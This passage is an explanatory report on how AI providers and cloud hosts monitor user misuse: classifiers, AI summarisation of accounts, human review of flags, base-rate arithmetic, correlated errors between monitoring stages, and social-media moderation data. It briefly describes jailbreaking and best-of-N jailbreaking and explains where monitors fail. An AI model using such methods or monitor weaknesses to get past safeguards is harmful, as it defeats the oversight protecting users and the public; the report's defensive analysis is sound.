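# Human Review and Automated Monitoring of AI Use

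## How AI services look for misuse and why human review is disputed

Companies that run AI models, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, check their services for fraud, cyberattacks, planned violence and other *misuse*, which they often call abuse. Misuse is any use of an AI service that breaks the provider's rules or the law. The companies examine exchanges, each made up of a *prompt*, which is what a user sends to the model, and an *output*, which is what the model returns. In *human review*, a person reads exchanges to judge whether they involve misuse. In *automated monitoring*, software, often an AI model, examines them and no person reads them. Both companies use both methods, and the dispute is about how much of the work should stay with human readers.

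This kind of monitoring covers what users do. It differs from human approval of an AI system's own decisions, such as when a bank employee signs off on a loan that a model recommended.

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but users still need to be monitored because refusals sometimes fail. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) notes that researchers have "jailbroken" models by wording requests to get past the trained restrictions. A provider that monitors use can spot early attempts and cut the user off before they make more.

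### One exchange, from prompt to appeal

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues at Anthropic, gives the example of a user who tells Claude to click a button on a website. The exchange reads the same whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks.

A message first goes through a *classifier*, a model that sorts text or images into categories such as harmful and harmless, usually with a score. A *flag* is the automated mark that an exchange or account may involve misuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers that run simultaneously during the conversation, each looking for one type of harm. When a classifier detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can give Claude extra instructions that change the reply, and in a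 narrow set of cases it can stop the reply altogether. Known images of child sexual abuse can be detected with a simpler tool, hash matching, in which software computes a digital fingerprint of each upload and compares it with a database of fingerprints. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, automated detection on ChatGPT usually leads to a warning or a blocked reply, and only very rarely to a ban.

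The request to click a button would probably pass all of this, since nothing in it is harmful.

If the provider deletes an exchange at once, nobody can review it later. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that a chat deleted by a consumer user leaves the company's systems within 30 days, but if the automated systems flag a chat as a violation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. Some business customers have *zero data retention*, an agreement that the provider does not store their prompts and outputs after processing them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) suspended that arrangement for the company's most capable models and required 30 days of storage. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that the company later dropped the requirement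 after customers objected.

Storage matters because some misuse is visible only across many interactions. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through, a pattern that a single prompt would not reveal. So providers also search across sessions and accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) emphasizes "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

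Sumers and colleagues explain how such a search can work. A language model compresses each exchange, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments) long, into a summary of a few hundred. It then summarises hundreds of these summaries, typically all from one user, into a report on what the account is being used for, with citations to representative exchanges. The model also sorts the usage into tiers of harm, which determine which reports go to a person. It is instructed to flag plainly harmful activity even if nobody has listed it in advance. The system detected attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which were not on the list.

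A flag from any of these systems can lead to a second review by a stronger model or a person. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which the second review is automated. The first stage screens all traffic using the internal signals that Claude computes while it produces a reply, which takes very little compute. Suspicious exchanges go to a more powerful classifier, which evaluates the prompt and output together. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because its flags lead only to this second check, not to a refusal.

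OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a second review by trained staff, who consider the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They may find a violation, pass the case up for closer review, or dismiss it. Sumers and colleagues report that Anthropic's reviewers began with the summary of the whole account. If they agreed that it suggested a violation, they read the exchanges it cited and a random sample of others. The click farm's operator might therefore send thousands of requests before a person reads one of them.

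The provider can then warn, restrict or ban the user. For customers who connect their own software to Claude, Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* ties warnings to running thresholds of violations across the customer's entire account. De Mello Barreto points out that a banned user can move to another company's model. The most serious step is a *referral*, a provider's report of a user to the police or another authority. OpenAI makes one when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, a standard that a click farm would be unlikely to meet. OpenAI first investigates cases that show signs of serious real-world harm more deeply, and it does not require the user to have specified a target, a means and a time.

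Finally, the user can appeal. OpenAI promises in *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) to reverse the sanction if the appeal succeeds, and Anthropic offers banned users a form. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts from January to June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. The report's January edition listed 1.45 million for the preceding half-year. In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans. The ban totals do not measure misuse, because they include bans for other breaches of the company's terms, such as opening an account from an unsupported country. The share of successful appeals, a little over a tenth, is not an error rate for bans in general, because the great majority of banned users never appealed and those who did may have had better grounds.

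### Three jobs for people

"Human review" can mean three quite different jobs, and much of the argument about it goes wrong because people have different ones in mind.

Sumers and colleagues argue that having people review even just the traffic that classifiers have not flagged would be impractical at the scale of modern AI services and could harm privacy.

OpenAI describes an arrangement in which a person reads only what software has flagged and decides whether the flag is right. Most of the dispute is about this arrangement. The cloud companies Microsoft and Amazon, which sell access to AI models, have their own rules on who may read flagged content.

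A person could instead supervise the system and leave ordinary cases to it. Supervisors sample the software's decisions to check their quality, audit the classifiers, and hear appeals. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes an enforcement team that regularly audits its classifiers and also decides edge cases, so these roles can overlap.

European policy uses specific terms for part of this distinction. *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by the law firm Kramer Levin, explains that a "human in the loop" can intervene in every decision cycle of a system, whereas a "human on the loop" takes part in its design and monitors its operation. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) lists design, real-time monitoring and later audits as points where people can apply their judgement, but warns that adding a person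 to the process does not by itself improve outcomes.

How many people each job takes is a matter of arithmetic, and the arithmetic is less intuitive than it looks.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day and 1 in 10,000 is misuse. This share, called the *base rate*, amounts to 1,000 cases of misuse a day among 9,999,000 harmless exchanges.

The service runs one classifier over every exchange. Its *recall*, the share of real misuse that it catches, is 90%, so it catches 900 of the 1,000 cases. Its *false positive rate*, the share of harmless exchanges that it wrongly flags, is 1%, so it also flags 99,990 of the 9,999,000 harmless exchanges. Its *precision*, the share of flags that are correct, is 900 out of the day's 100,890, or about 0.9%.

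In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*:

precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied this reasoning to computer security, where software searches activity logs for break-ins. The paper starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that 1 person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive still has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many more healthy people than sick ones. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits what a security monitor can do far more than the detection rate does.

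The same is true of the invented service. Raising the classifier's recall from 90% to 100% would increase precision only slightly, to about 1%. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would increase precision to about 8%. For half of all flags to be correct, the classifier could flag only about 1 in 11,000 harmless exchanges.

If a human reviewer needs three minutes for each flag, checking the classifier's 100,890 flags takes about 5,040 hours, or one eight-hour day's work for about 630 reviewers. Reading all 10 million exchanges at the same pace would take 62,500 reviewers. More than 99 of every 100 flagged exchanges are harmless, and Axelsson suspected that staff who see so many false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm.

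If a second automated stage re-examines the flags, keeping 90% of the true ones and clearing 99% of the false ones, about 1,810 flags remain, 810 of them correct.

| | One classifier | Two automated stages |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse flagged, out of 1,000 cases | 900 | 810 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | 99,990 | about 1,000 |
| Total flags | 100,890 | about 1,810 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 45% |
| Reviewers needed | about 630 | 12 |

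This saving means the service misses 190 cases a day instead of 100, and reviewers never see the additional 90. Each exchange is also counted separately here. A provider that groups flags by account, as Anthropic does with its summaries, might need even fewer reviewers, though each case would take longer.

A larger problem is that the calculation assumes the two stages err independently, so that the second stage is no more likely to flag a harmless exchange the first has flagged than any other harmless exchange. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI tools for security testing, gives the rule in terms of odds. Each stage multiplies the odds that a flag is correct by its likelihood ratio, which is its recall divided by its false positive rate. Here that ratio is 90 for each stage, so the two stages raise the odds from 1 to 9,999 to 8,100 to 9,999, a 45% chance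 that a flag is correct. The paper also shows that the gain shrinks as the two stages' errors become more correlated, until two stages do no better than one.

The two stages might make correlated errors. If one classifier flags a crime novelist's murder plot, the next will quite possibly flag it too. If the second stage clears only half of the false flags instead of 99%, about 50,800 flags remain, precision is 1.6%, and the service needs about 318 reviewers instead of 12.

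Research on other tasks suggests a real risk that both models in a two-stage monitor will make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined a design closer to the two-stage monitor, in which a cheap classifier-like model grades texts first and can pass uncertain cases to a language model. On the errors that the cheap models made most confidently, more than 85% of the language models' verdicts repeated the mistake, compared with about half if the errors had been independent.

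Neither paper tested the detection of misuse, and two stages need not be so alike. Anthropic found in testing that its first stage, which uses little compute and works from Claude's internal signals, and its ordinary classifier, which works from the text, each caught things the other missed. The combined system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real traffic. That is a twentieth of the false positive rate in the invented example, but at 10 million exchanges a day it would still mean about 5,000 wrongful refusals. The estimate of twelve reviewers for the invented service is best read as assuming that its second stage is different enough from its first.

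### What each side claims

One argument for human review is that people can better judge context, such as whether a question about poisons comes from a novelist or a poisoner. OpenAI says it employs trained readers because automated systems may pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance". Researchers could test whether people are more accurate by giving people and software the same flagged exchanges, with the right answers known from another source, and counting the mistakes. A realistic test would also include reviewers who know what the software decided, as reviewers of flags always do. They may show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's judgement without checking it enough.

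Defenders of human review also argue that someone must answer for a sanction. A ban can cut people off from a tool they work with, and a referral can bring the police to their door. Defenders want an identifiable person to have made that decision and to be able to explain it. Whether a company meets this standard depends on whether its reviewers have the time and authority to overrule the software, and on what happens when they get a case wrong. A reviewer who approves every flag adds only a signature. EDPS addresses this problem when it says that a human in the process should not serve "to deflect accountability for the system's decisions".

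Mistakes also need a remedy, and on this view a human must provide it. Ranking Digital Rights' *G6(b). Process for content moderation appeals* includes a yes-or-no question on whether a company clearly discloses that at least one human who took no part in the original action reviews each appeal. Some laws also require or reward review by a person. The number of successful appeals does not show whether human reviewers correct more errors than a fresh automated check would. Finding out would require re-examining a sample of the bans that were upheld on appeal.

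Last, defenders say that the public trusts control it can see. Researchers can test this by showing people the same decision, telling some that a person made it and others that software did, and comparing how much each group trusts it. They should also tell the first group that the person had to read the user's chats to decide, since that could lower trust.

The first argument for automation is usually volume. Anthropic reports that its classifiers must process trillions of tokens, and nobody proposes hiring people to read that much. Volume rules out human review of every exchange, but it is a much weaker argument against human review of flagged exchanges, because the invented service needed 630, 318 or 12 reviewers depending entirely on how good its filters were. For a real company, the useful figures would be how long flags wait for review and how many no one ever opens.

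Advocates of automation add that human reviewers tire and disagree. This can be tested by giving the same exchanges to several reviewers, or to the same reviewer twice, and by checking whether accuracy falls over a shift or when real cases are rare. However, a consistent classifier is not necessarily accurate, since it can repeat the same mistake thousands of times.

Human review also raises privacy concerns. De Mello Barreto observes that conversations with AI, unlike bank records, can expose intimate thoughts and personal relationships, and sketches a monitoring regime in which automated systems scan only for set indicators of catastrophic risk. This assumes that being read by a person is more intrusive than being scanned by a program. Surveys can show whether users feel this way, and the record of leaks and improper access can show whether they have reason to. Better software protects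 privacy even if people still make the final decision, because they read fewer harmless exchanges. Because misuse is rare, reviewers at the invented service read 99,990 harmless exchanges a day with one classifier, but only about 1,000 with two good stages.

The boldest claim for automation, that good software with audits can match human reviewers, is also the hardest to check. An auditor can measure precision by reading a sample of flagged exchanges, but recall is harder to measure because the missed misuse is among the unflagged ones. At the invented service, the first classifier leaves 100 missed cases among 9.9 million unflagged exchanges. An auditor who spent 500 hours reading 10,000 of these at random would find about 0.1 missed cases on average. Auditors must therefore look where misuse is more likely, or plant test cases and count how many the system catches, though planted cases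 measure recall only for the kinds of misuse that the testers thought to include.

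## Azure and Bedrock: who may read flagged prompts

Many businesses rent AI models from a cloud company instead of buying them from the developer. Microsoft's Azure service hosts OpenAI's models, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others through its Bedrock service. A hospital or law firm that builds a tool this way sends patients' or clients' information through the cloud company's computers, so it will want to know whether anyone there can read it. Both companies answer this in their public documentation, and both have changed their answers. Microsoft has moved review work from people to software since 2024, while AWS introduced human review for a few models in 2026.

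These documents show what the companies promise and what they reserve the right to do, but not how many exchanges staff actually read.

### How Azure handles a flag

In the system Microsoft described in July 2025, classifiers check prompts and outputs for harmful text or images and assign a severity level. Other software scores the customer's pattern of use based on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks deliberate, so repeated jailbreak attempts raise the score. Exchanges that either step flags can go to a review, which confirms or corrects the software's finding. Once confirmed abuse passes a threshold, Microsoft emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem before losing access. Customers whose abuse is severe or recurring may not get that chance.

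The system assesses a customer's Azure resource, roughly one installation of the service, rather than the individual who typed the prompt. One abusive member of the public can therefore put a company's whole chatbot at risk. Microsoft made this distinction between resource and individual in March 2024, when it offered customers a separate, fully automated tool for ranking their own users by likely abuse.

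Le (2026), a customer using free startup credits, complained that Azure had reported suspicious activity after a single run and that no model would deploy for several days. A Microsoft moderator confirmed that Azure's abuse detection had temporarily blocked the resource. Le also objected to having to pay for support to get the block lifted. The exchange does not show whether the detection was wrong.

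### A language model takes the first look

In 2024, people reviewed the flagged prompts. Aoki Egle (2024), in *Abuse Monitoring human review location*, quoted the wording from July of that year that "authorized Microsoft employees may assess the flagged content". The September 2024 revision of Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* stated that the service stored all prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and that reviewers could open only the flagged ones. Microsoft added AI review on 18 November 2024, according to the page's change log.

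By July 2025, a language model reviewed a sample of the flagged exchanges by default. A person might review an exchange if the model's confidence fell below a set threshold in a complex case, or if the automated review was unavailable. The monitoring system did not store exchanges that only the model reviewed.

The version of 9 April 2026 keeps this order, which Microsoft now applies to "Azure Direct Models", a wider group of models that it hosts itself. The data page of 1 May 2026 is vaguer about human reviewers, who Microsoft says carry out additional reviews "as necessary". The page also drops the sentence about storing everything for 30 days and refers instead to a store of exchanges for human review.

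This design assumes that people judge context better than the model, but they see only the flags on which the model has low confidence. Suppose the model reviews 1,000 flags, is confident about 900 of them and gets 5% of those wrong. People review the other 100. Even if they judge every one correctly, 45 wrong decisions stand. How well the design works depends on how often the model is confidently wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment is a reason to check, because language models in it repeated most of the cheap graders' most confident mistakes. Microsoft could have staff read a random sample of the model's confident verdicts. Its documentation doesn't mention such a check or give the confidence threshold.

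### Who can look, and who can opt out

Microsoft reviewers look up individual exchanges by request number, from a secured workstation, after a team manager approves the access. They cannot browse customers' traffic. Microsoft keeps a separate data store in each geography. For services deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located in that area.

Aoki Egle's company used a data centre in Japan and wanted to know whether the people reviewing its prompts would also be in Japan, or at least not in China, North Korea or Russia. Microsoft makes no promise in its documentation about reviewers' location outside the European area. The controls reduce the opportunities for snooping, but human review is still a problem for a customer whose duty of confidentiality forbids any outside reader.

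For such customers Microsoft offers an exemption called *modified abuse monitoring*. If Microsoft approves the request, it does not store the customer's exchanges for human review and no employee reads them. According to the 2024 text, the exemption was meant for sensitive or legally regulated data where misuse was unlikely. As of June 2026, Microsoft offered it only to customers and partners managed by one of its account teams or belonging to an eligible programme, and warned that some advanced models might have stricter criteria. Applicants must also promise to have their own measures for complying with Microsoft's code of conduct. In *Regarding Azure OpenAI service optout form*, a customer posting as Eight (2025) had been unable to complete the form and asked other users what measures to specify.

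eDiscovery Today's *Microsoft Employees Might Review Your Azure AI Prompts and Responses* (2024) reported an early complaint about the restriction from Casey Flaherty, who had assumed that Azure's AI service treated confidential data the way Azure's cloud storage did. Flaherty found that only managed customers could apply and that Microsoft was not accepting requests to become one. Microsoft had opted its own Copilot out of human review.

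Under the May 2026 text, software, including AI models, may still examine exempt customers' exchanges as they happen. If it detects signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can limit the customer's access and may ask the customer to accept human review "to reduce the risk of future limitations on access". Human review may protect the customer here, because a reviewer can find that the software was mistaken. A customer that refuses review keeps its confidentiality but must accept the software's errors.

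Microsoft, which sells access both with and without human review, also warns that without it "detection of potential abuse may be less accurate". "Less accurate" could mean more missed misuse, more false alarms or both. Microsoft publishes no figures for the difference, which could be tiny.

Microsoft could measure some of it by counting how often its reviewers overturn the language model's decisions. Comparing exempt customers with the rest would be less informative. If exempt customers really are low-risk, a larger share of their flags would be wrong simply because fewer of their prompts are abusive.

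### Bedrock adds human readers

Amazon initially had no human reviewers for Bedrock. In August 2024, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described the system as "fully automated", with "no human review of, or access to, user inputs or model outputs", and the same statement was still there on 23 April 2026. Classifiers labelled exchanges by type of harm and level of confidence, and AWS checked those results for recurring violations without storing the exchanges. When AWS found a potential violation, it could email customers to ask how they were using the service. Customers who did not reply or would not comply could lose access.

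AWS could ask a customer for an explanation but could not read the flagged prompts. This protects confidentiality well, but a dishonest customer could invent a harmless explanation, and AWS would have no stored text to check it against. The arrangement lasted a long time, which shows that a large cloud company can sell AI models without having people read prompts. It does not show how much misuse went undetected, and AWS gives no detection rates in these documents.

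ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, compared AWS's terms of 29 May and 1 June 2026. The June version no longer described abuse detection as automated, and it allowed Bedrock to store inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to detect violations.

On 9 June, AWS launched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. To use it, customers had to agree to 30 days of data storage and possible human review. Anthropic required both so that it could find misuse spread over many exchanges. AWS told customers that their data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". As of 16 June, AWS's *Data retention* listed sharing with the developer as the only mode allowed for Fable 5 and for Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions. The rules for older models did not change.

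InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) collected the objections. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that Bedrock's whole value had been its neutrality between businesses and model developers. A practitioner in Germany called the change a deal breaker. Someone who handled health data asked whether Anthropic would sign the agreement that US health privacy rules require, since the existing one was with AWS. Most of these complaints were about which company would hold the data, and would have applied even if only software had examined it. Soon afterwards, on 12 June, AWS withdrew both models at Anthropic's request, citing a US export control directive.

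Fable 5 later returned, and AWS took over reading flagged prompts, though the exact date of the switch is unclear. Anthropic had stated by 26 July that stored Bedrock data stayed within AWS, but ConductAtlas found a clause on transferring content to Anthropic in AWS's terms of 20 August. The clause was gone from the terms of 1 September. At about that time, AWS launched Fable 5.1 with a setting called "aws_review", under which AWS stores the exchanges and Amazon's own staff do the human review. Mitchell (2026), in *AWS adds Claude Fable 5.1 to Bedrock & AWS platform*, described the setting as new on 8 September.

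Customers who relied on Bedrock's change log would have missed much of this. As of 27 August, AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* listed corrected code samples and updated endpoint guidance for that summer, but no revision of the abuse-detection or retention rules. Microsoft's change log at least gives the date when AI review began. If human review is supposed to make a provider answerable to its customers, those customers need to know when it starts and who does it.

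### The rules at the end of 2026

By 23 November, AWS reviewed content only for models whose developer required human review, namely Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. According to the European edition of its 4 November abuse-detection page, AWS stores all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days and examines it with software, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag. The same page says that for most OpenAI models, AWS stores only flagged traffic, also for up to 30 days, and examines it with software. AWS may store and review apparent child sexual abuse material whatever the model.

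| Service and models | Exchanges stored for monitoring | Who examines flagged exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Direct Models, including OpenAI's | Those set aside for human review | A language model, then Microsoft staff if necessary |
| Bedrock: most OpenAI models | Flagged exchanges, up to 30 days | Software only |
| Bedrock: Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | All exchanges, up to 30 days | Software, then possibly AWS staff |
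| Bedrock: Claude Opus 4.8 | None | Software only |

The November retention page is less precise about which Fable exchanges people may read. It says AWS may review customer data "on any request", without limiting this to flagged traffic. A company that sets a policy allowing storage but blocking human review loses access to the Fable models.

Anthropic has eased its storage rule so that customers eligible for a programme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS plans to let them keep the stored exchanges in their own accounts, under their own encryption keys. Review would be automated, and Anthropic's usual requirement of human review for these models would not apply.

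OpenAI's models allow the most direct comparison because both clouds sell them. On Azure, a Microsoft employee may read a flagged exchange if the language model reviewing it cannot settle the case, while on Bedrock the decision is left to software. If people catch a good deal that software misses, Bedrock's monitoring of these models is weaker than Azure's, but if they catch very little, Azure is exposing customers' data for a small gain. Neither company has published results that would show which is true.

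AWS introduced human review on Bedrock under the Fable rules because Anthropic made it a condition of selling the model. AWS has not reported that its automated system was failing, and it still uses software alone for models whose developers do not require human review. This suggests that whether a person can read a Bedrock customer's prompts depends more on the developer's terms than on any measured difference in accuracy.

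Both clouds are also most willing to waive human review for selected customers. A sensible argument for this is that a bank with a long contract and a compliance department is probably less likely to misuse a model than a customer who opened an account yesterday. But the exemption covers the account, whoever is using it, so if a criminal steals the bank's login details, only software examines the criminal's prompts.

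## Social media moderation with fewer human reviewers

Microsoft and Amazon have not published how accuracy changes when people stop reading flagged prompts. Social media offers some evidence, because YouTube and Facebook published quarterly figures on what they removed in 2020, when they had far fewer reviewers. Both companies sent reviewers home that March as Covid-19 spread, and relied more on software.

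### YouTube casts a wider net

Before the pandemic, YouTube's software flagged videos that might break the rules for reviewers to check. Every quarter, the reviewers cleared millions of them. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* describes the two options the company had with fewer reviewers. It could remove only what the remaining staff had time to check, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos up. Or it could let the software remove videos unchecked, knowing that some would be harmless. It chose the second. For violent extremism and child safety, it accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

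Tubefilter (2020), a trade publication, reported the totals for late 2019, and MyJoyOnline gave the exact number of appeals for the next two quarters. The last row below covers a much later quarter, using figures displayed in Google's *Transparency Report* in February 2025.

| Quarter | Videos removed | Removals appealed | Videos reinstated | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
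| October to December 2019 | 5.9 million | 109,000 | 24,000 | 22% |
| January to March 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | about 41,000 | 25% |
| April to June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | about 160,000 | about 50% |
| Later quarter | 9.1 million | 369,000 | 46,000 | 13% |

Appeals to YouTube doubled in the spring of 2020 mainly because removals nearly doubled. Uploaders appealed 2.7% of removals in the first quarter and 2.9% in the second. But they won much more often, and YouTube restored about 14 of every 1,000 removed videos on appeal, up from about 7. The true number of mistakes was probably higher, since most uploaders never appealed. YouTube also withheld strikes, the penalties that can eventually lead to the loss of a channel, for most videos that no person had reviewed. That gave uploaders less reason to appeal and may have changed which of them did.

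YouTube began bringing reviewers back that September. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, explained why in a Financial Times report, which Low (2020) reposted in *Why YouTube Had To Replace AI With Humans For Pandemic Content Moderation*. He said that software could find potentially harmful videos but was often not as good at deciding which to remove. Trained reviewers made more nuanced decisions, especially about hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. Mohan also defended the software's speed, saying that more than half of the videos removed that spring had never been viewed.

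People had never found many of the videos that YouTube removed. Software first detected 95% of those removed in the second quarter of 2020, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). YouTube (2023) put the share at over 94% in late 2022, when removals were down to 5.6 million. Reviewers had decided whether to remove the flagged videos, and YouTube now says that most automated flags again go to a person before the company acts.

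In the later quarter shown in the table, YouTube removed almost as many videos as in the spring of 2020, but only 13% of appeals succeeded. A large number of removals therefore doesn't have to lead to a high rate of successful appeals. The difference may be due to human review or to improvements in the software.

### Facebook runs short of decisions to copy

At Facebook, the shortage of reviewers instead led to less action against some harmful content. Reviewers could not judge very graphic material at home with family around them, so the company had to wait until it could bring a few of them back to an office. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, Guy Rosen (2020), then Facebook's vice president for integrity, reported less action against suicide and self-injury content on both Facebook and Instagram, and against child exploitation on Instagram. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says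 Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* gives the figures for the quarter covered by that report, and Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020) gives those for the next quarter.

| Posts acted on | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 | July to September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 277,400 | 1.3 million |
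| Child nudity and exploitation, Instagram | about 1 million | 481,000 | 1.0 million |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

Software's reliance on human reviewers helps explain why it struggled with the most serious content. In Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020), Rosen explains that automation often extends one reviewer's decision to many more posts, and the August report describes software that removes identical or nearly identical copies. If nobody judges the first copy, the software has nothing to match the others against, so the absence of one reviewer can leave up thousands of posts that would otherwise have been removed.

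The Instagram figures fit that account well, since enforcement against self-harm content fell by 79% and then recovered. The figures for Facebook itself fit it less well, since action against child exploitation rose during the same shortage. Action against suicide and self-injury content on Facebook fell from 1.7 million posts to 911,000. But Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) shows that this count had gone from 2.5 million to 5 million and down to 1.7 million over the previous three quarters, even though reviewers were at work for nearly all of that time.

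The hate speech count, by contrast, jumped to 22.5 million posts, which Rosen credited to better detection in English and wider automation in languages such as Spanish, Arabic and Burmese. It is hard to say whether the software was right about those posts, because Facebook had almost stopped hearing appeals. Users could register disagreement, but Facebook warned them that it probably would not look again. Staff examined the complaints in bulk. Gizmodo noted that Facebook restored 533,000 posts in the terrorism category without an appeal, in a quarter when it acted on 8.7 million.

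### What else changed in 2020

YouTube lost reviewers and lowered its threshold for removal in the same months. Both changes led to extra mistakes, but the figures don't show how many came from each. With a higher threshold, the software would have wrongly removed fewer videos and missed more harmful ones.

Facebook improved its detection tools while its reviewers were away, and also began using AI to rank posts so that reviewers saw the most serious first. Some reviewers returned before the quarter ended. The posts had also changed. Between April and June, Facebook removed over 7 million pieces of misinformation about Covid-19, a subject that had barely existed six months earlier.

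The measurements were also poor. Facebook could not estimate how common nudity and graphic violence were on its site that spring, so a drop in removals might mean that more such content stayed up or that users posted less of it. The digital rights group EFF complained that the August report omitted information needed to analyse the company's moderation. In *Facebook's Transparency Reporting Continues to Obscure the Scope and Impact*, the anti-hate organisation ADL asked for separate counts of decisions by AI and by people. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* lists later revisions to several of the 2020 figures.

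In 2020, the two companies were coping with a sudden shortage of reviewers, using software that predates today's large language models. The episode therefore provides little evidence of how a carefully planned automated system would perform now.

### One day of Twitter, labelled by hand

A better test would take a known set of posts, establish which ones break the rules, and check how software classifies them. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, first released in April. They started with all 375 million public tweets from one 24-hour period in September 2022, about a month before Elon Musk bought Twitter. From these they drew samples in eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and from four countries (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya). The twelve samples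 totalled 540,000 tweets. Each had 30,000 picked at random and 15,000 picked with a preference for those that had quickly attracted likes, replies and reposts.

Three native speakers read each tweet and labelled it hateful, offensive or neutral. Hateful tweets attacked a group defined by a trait such as race, religion or gender, or incited violence against it, which Twitter's rules prohibited. Offensive tweets were abusive or profane but didn't target such a group, and the hate speech policy allowed them. The lead author checked every tweet that any reader had called hateful, and the majority label was then used. The readers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

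About 0.29% of tweets were hateful, averaged across the languages. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Compared with otherwise similar neutral tweets, scam tweets were 29 percentage points more likely to have disappeared and adult content was 17 points more likely, while the difference for hateful tweets was close to zero. Users had deleted some of the missing tweets themselves, so Twitter removed fewer than the disappearances suggest.

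To see whether software could have done better by itself, the team tested the most downloaded open-source hate speech classifiers for each language, up to five per language. They also tested Perspective API, a widely used commercial service that scores text for toxicity, and GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model that came out years after the tweets were posted.

The classifiers and Perspective score each tweet, and a platform would have to choose a cut-off score above which it removes tweets. No cut-off worked, because any low enough to catch most of the hate also flagged a great many harmless tweets, and any high enough to spare the harmless tweets missed most of the hate. Perspective was the best of the scoring systems in all eight languages. Its average precision, which summarises the share of correct flags across all cut-offs and would be 1 for a perfect system, was 0.31 for French, 0.11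 for English and 0.02 for Turkish. GPT-5.1, which answered only yes or no, caught a large share of the hate but with very low precision.

The models' mistakes usually involved language that only sounded hateful. Of the 0.5% of tweets that the best models scored highest, 38% were offensive but not hateful. Others quoted or discussed a hateful remark, or could not be understood without context.

The result for GPT-5.1 should be treated with some caution. The researchers gave it one prompt and one tweet at a time, with no tuning. The prompt told the model to count "subtle or implicit negativity" toward a group as hate, whereas the study defines hate speech for its human readers as direct attacks and incitement. Some of the model's false alarms may come from that difference, and newer models may do better. The study also treats the human majority as correct by definition, so it can measure how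 well software reproduces people's judgement but cannot show that people judge better.

### Software ranks, people decide

The same scores were useless for automatic removal but good for sorting tweets for human review. About half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. In a batch of a million tweets with 2,900 hateful ones, the top 3.2% would be 32,000 tweets, about 1,450 of them hateful. Deleting them all would remove 21 harmless tweets for every hateful one, but a person reading them would find hateful tweets about 16 times as often as in a random sample.

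Tonneau and colleagues simulated a platform that works this way. It multiplies each tweet's hate score by the logarithm of its early engagement (plus one), so that hateful posts with an audience rise to the top, and moderators read down the list as far as they can. With *M* moderators each reading 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, and three moderators reading each tweet, the number of tweets they can settle in a day is:

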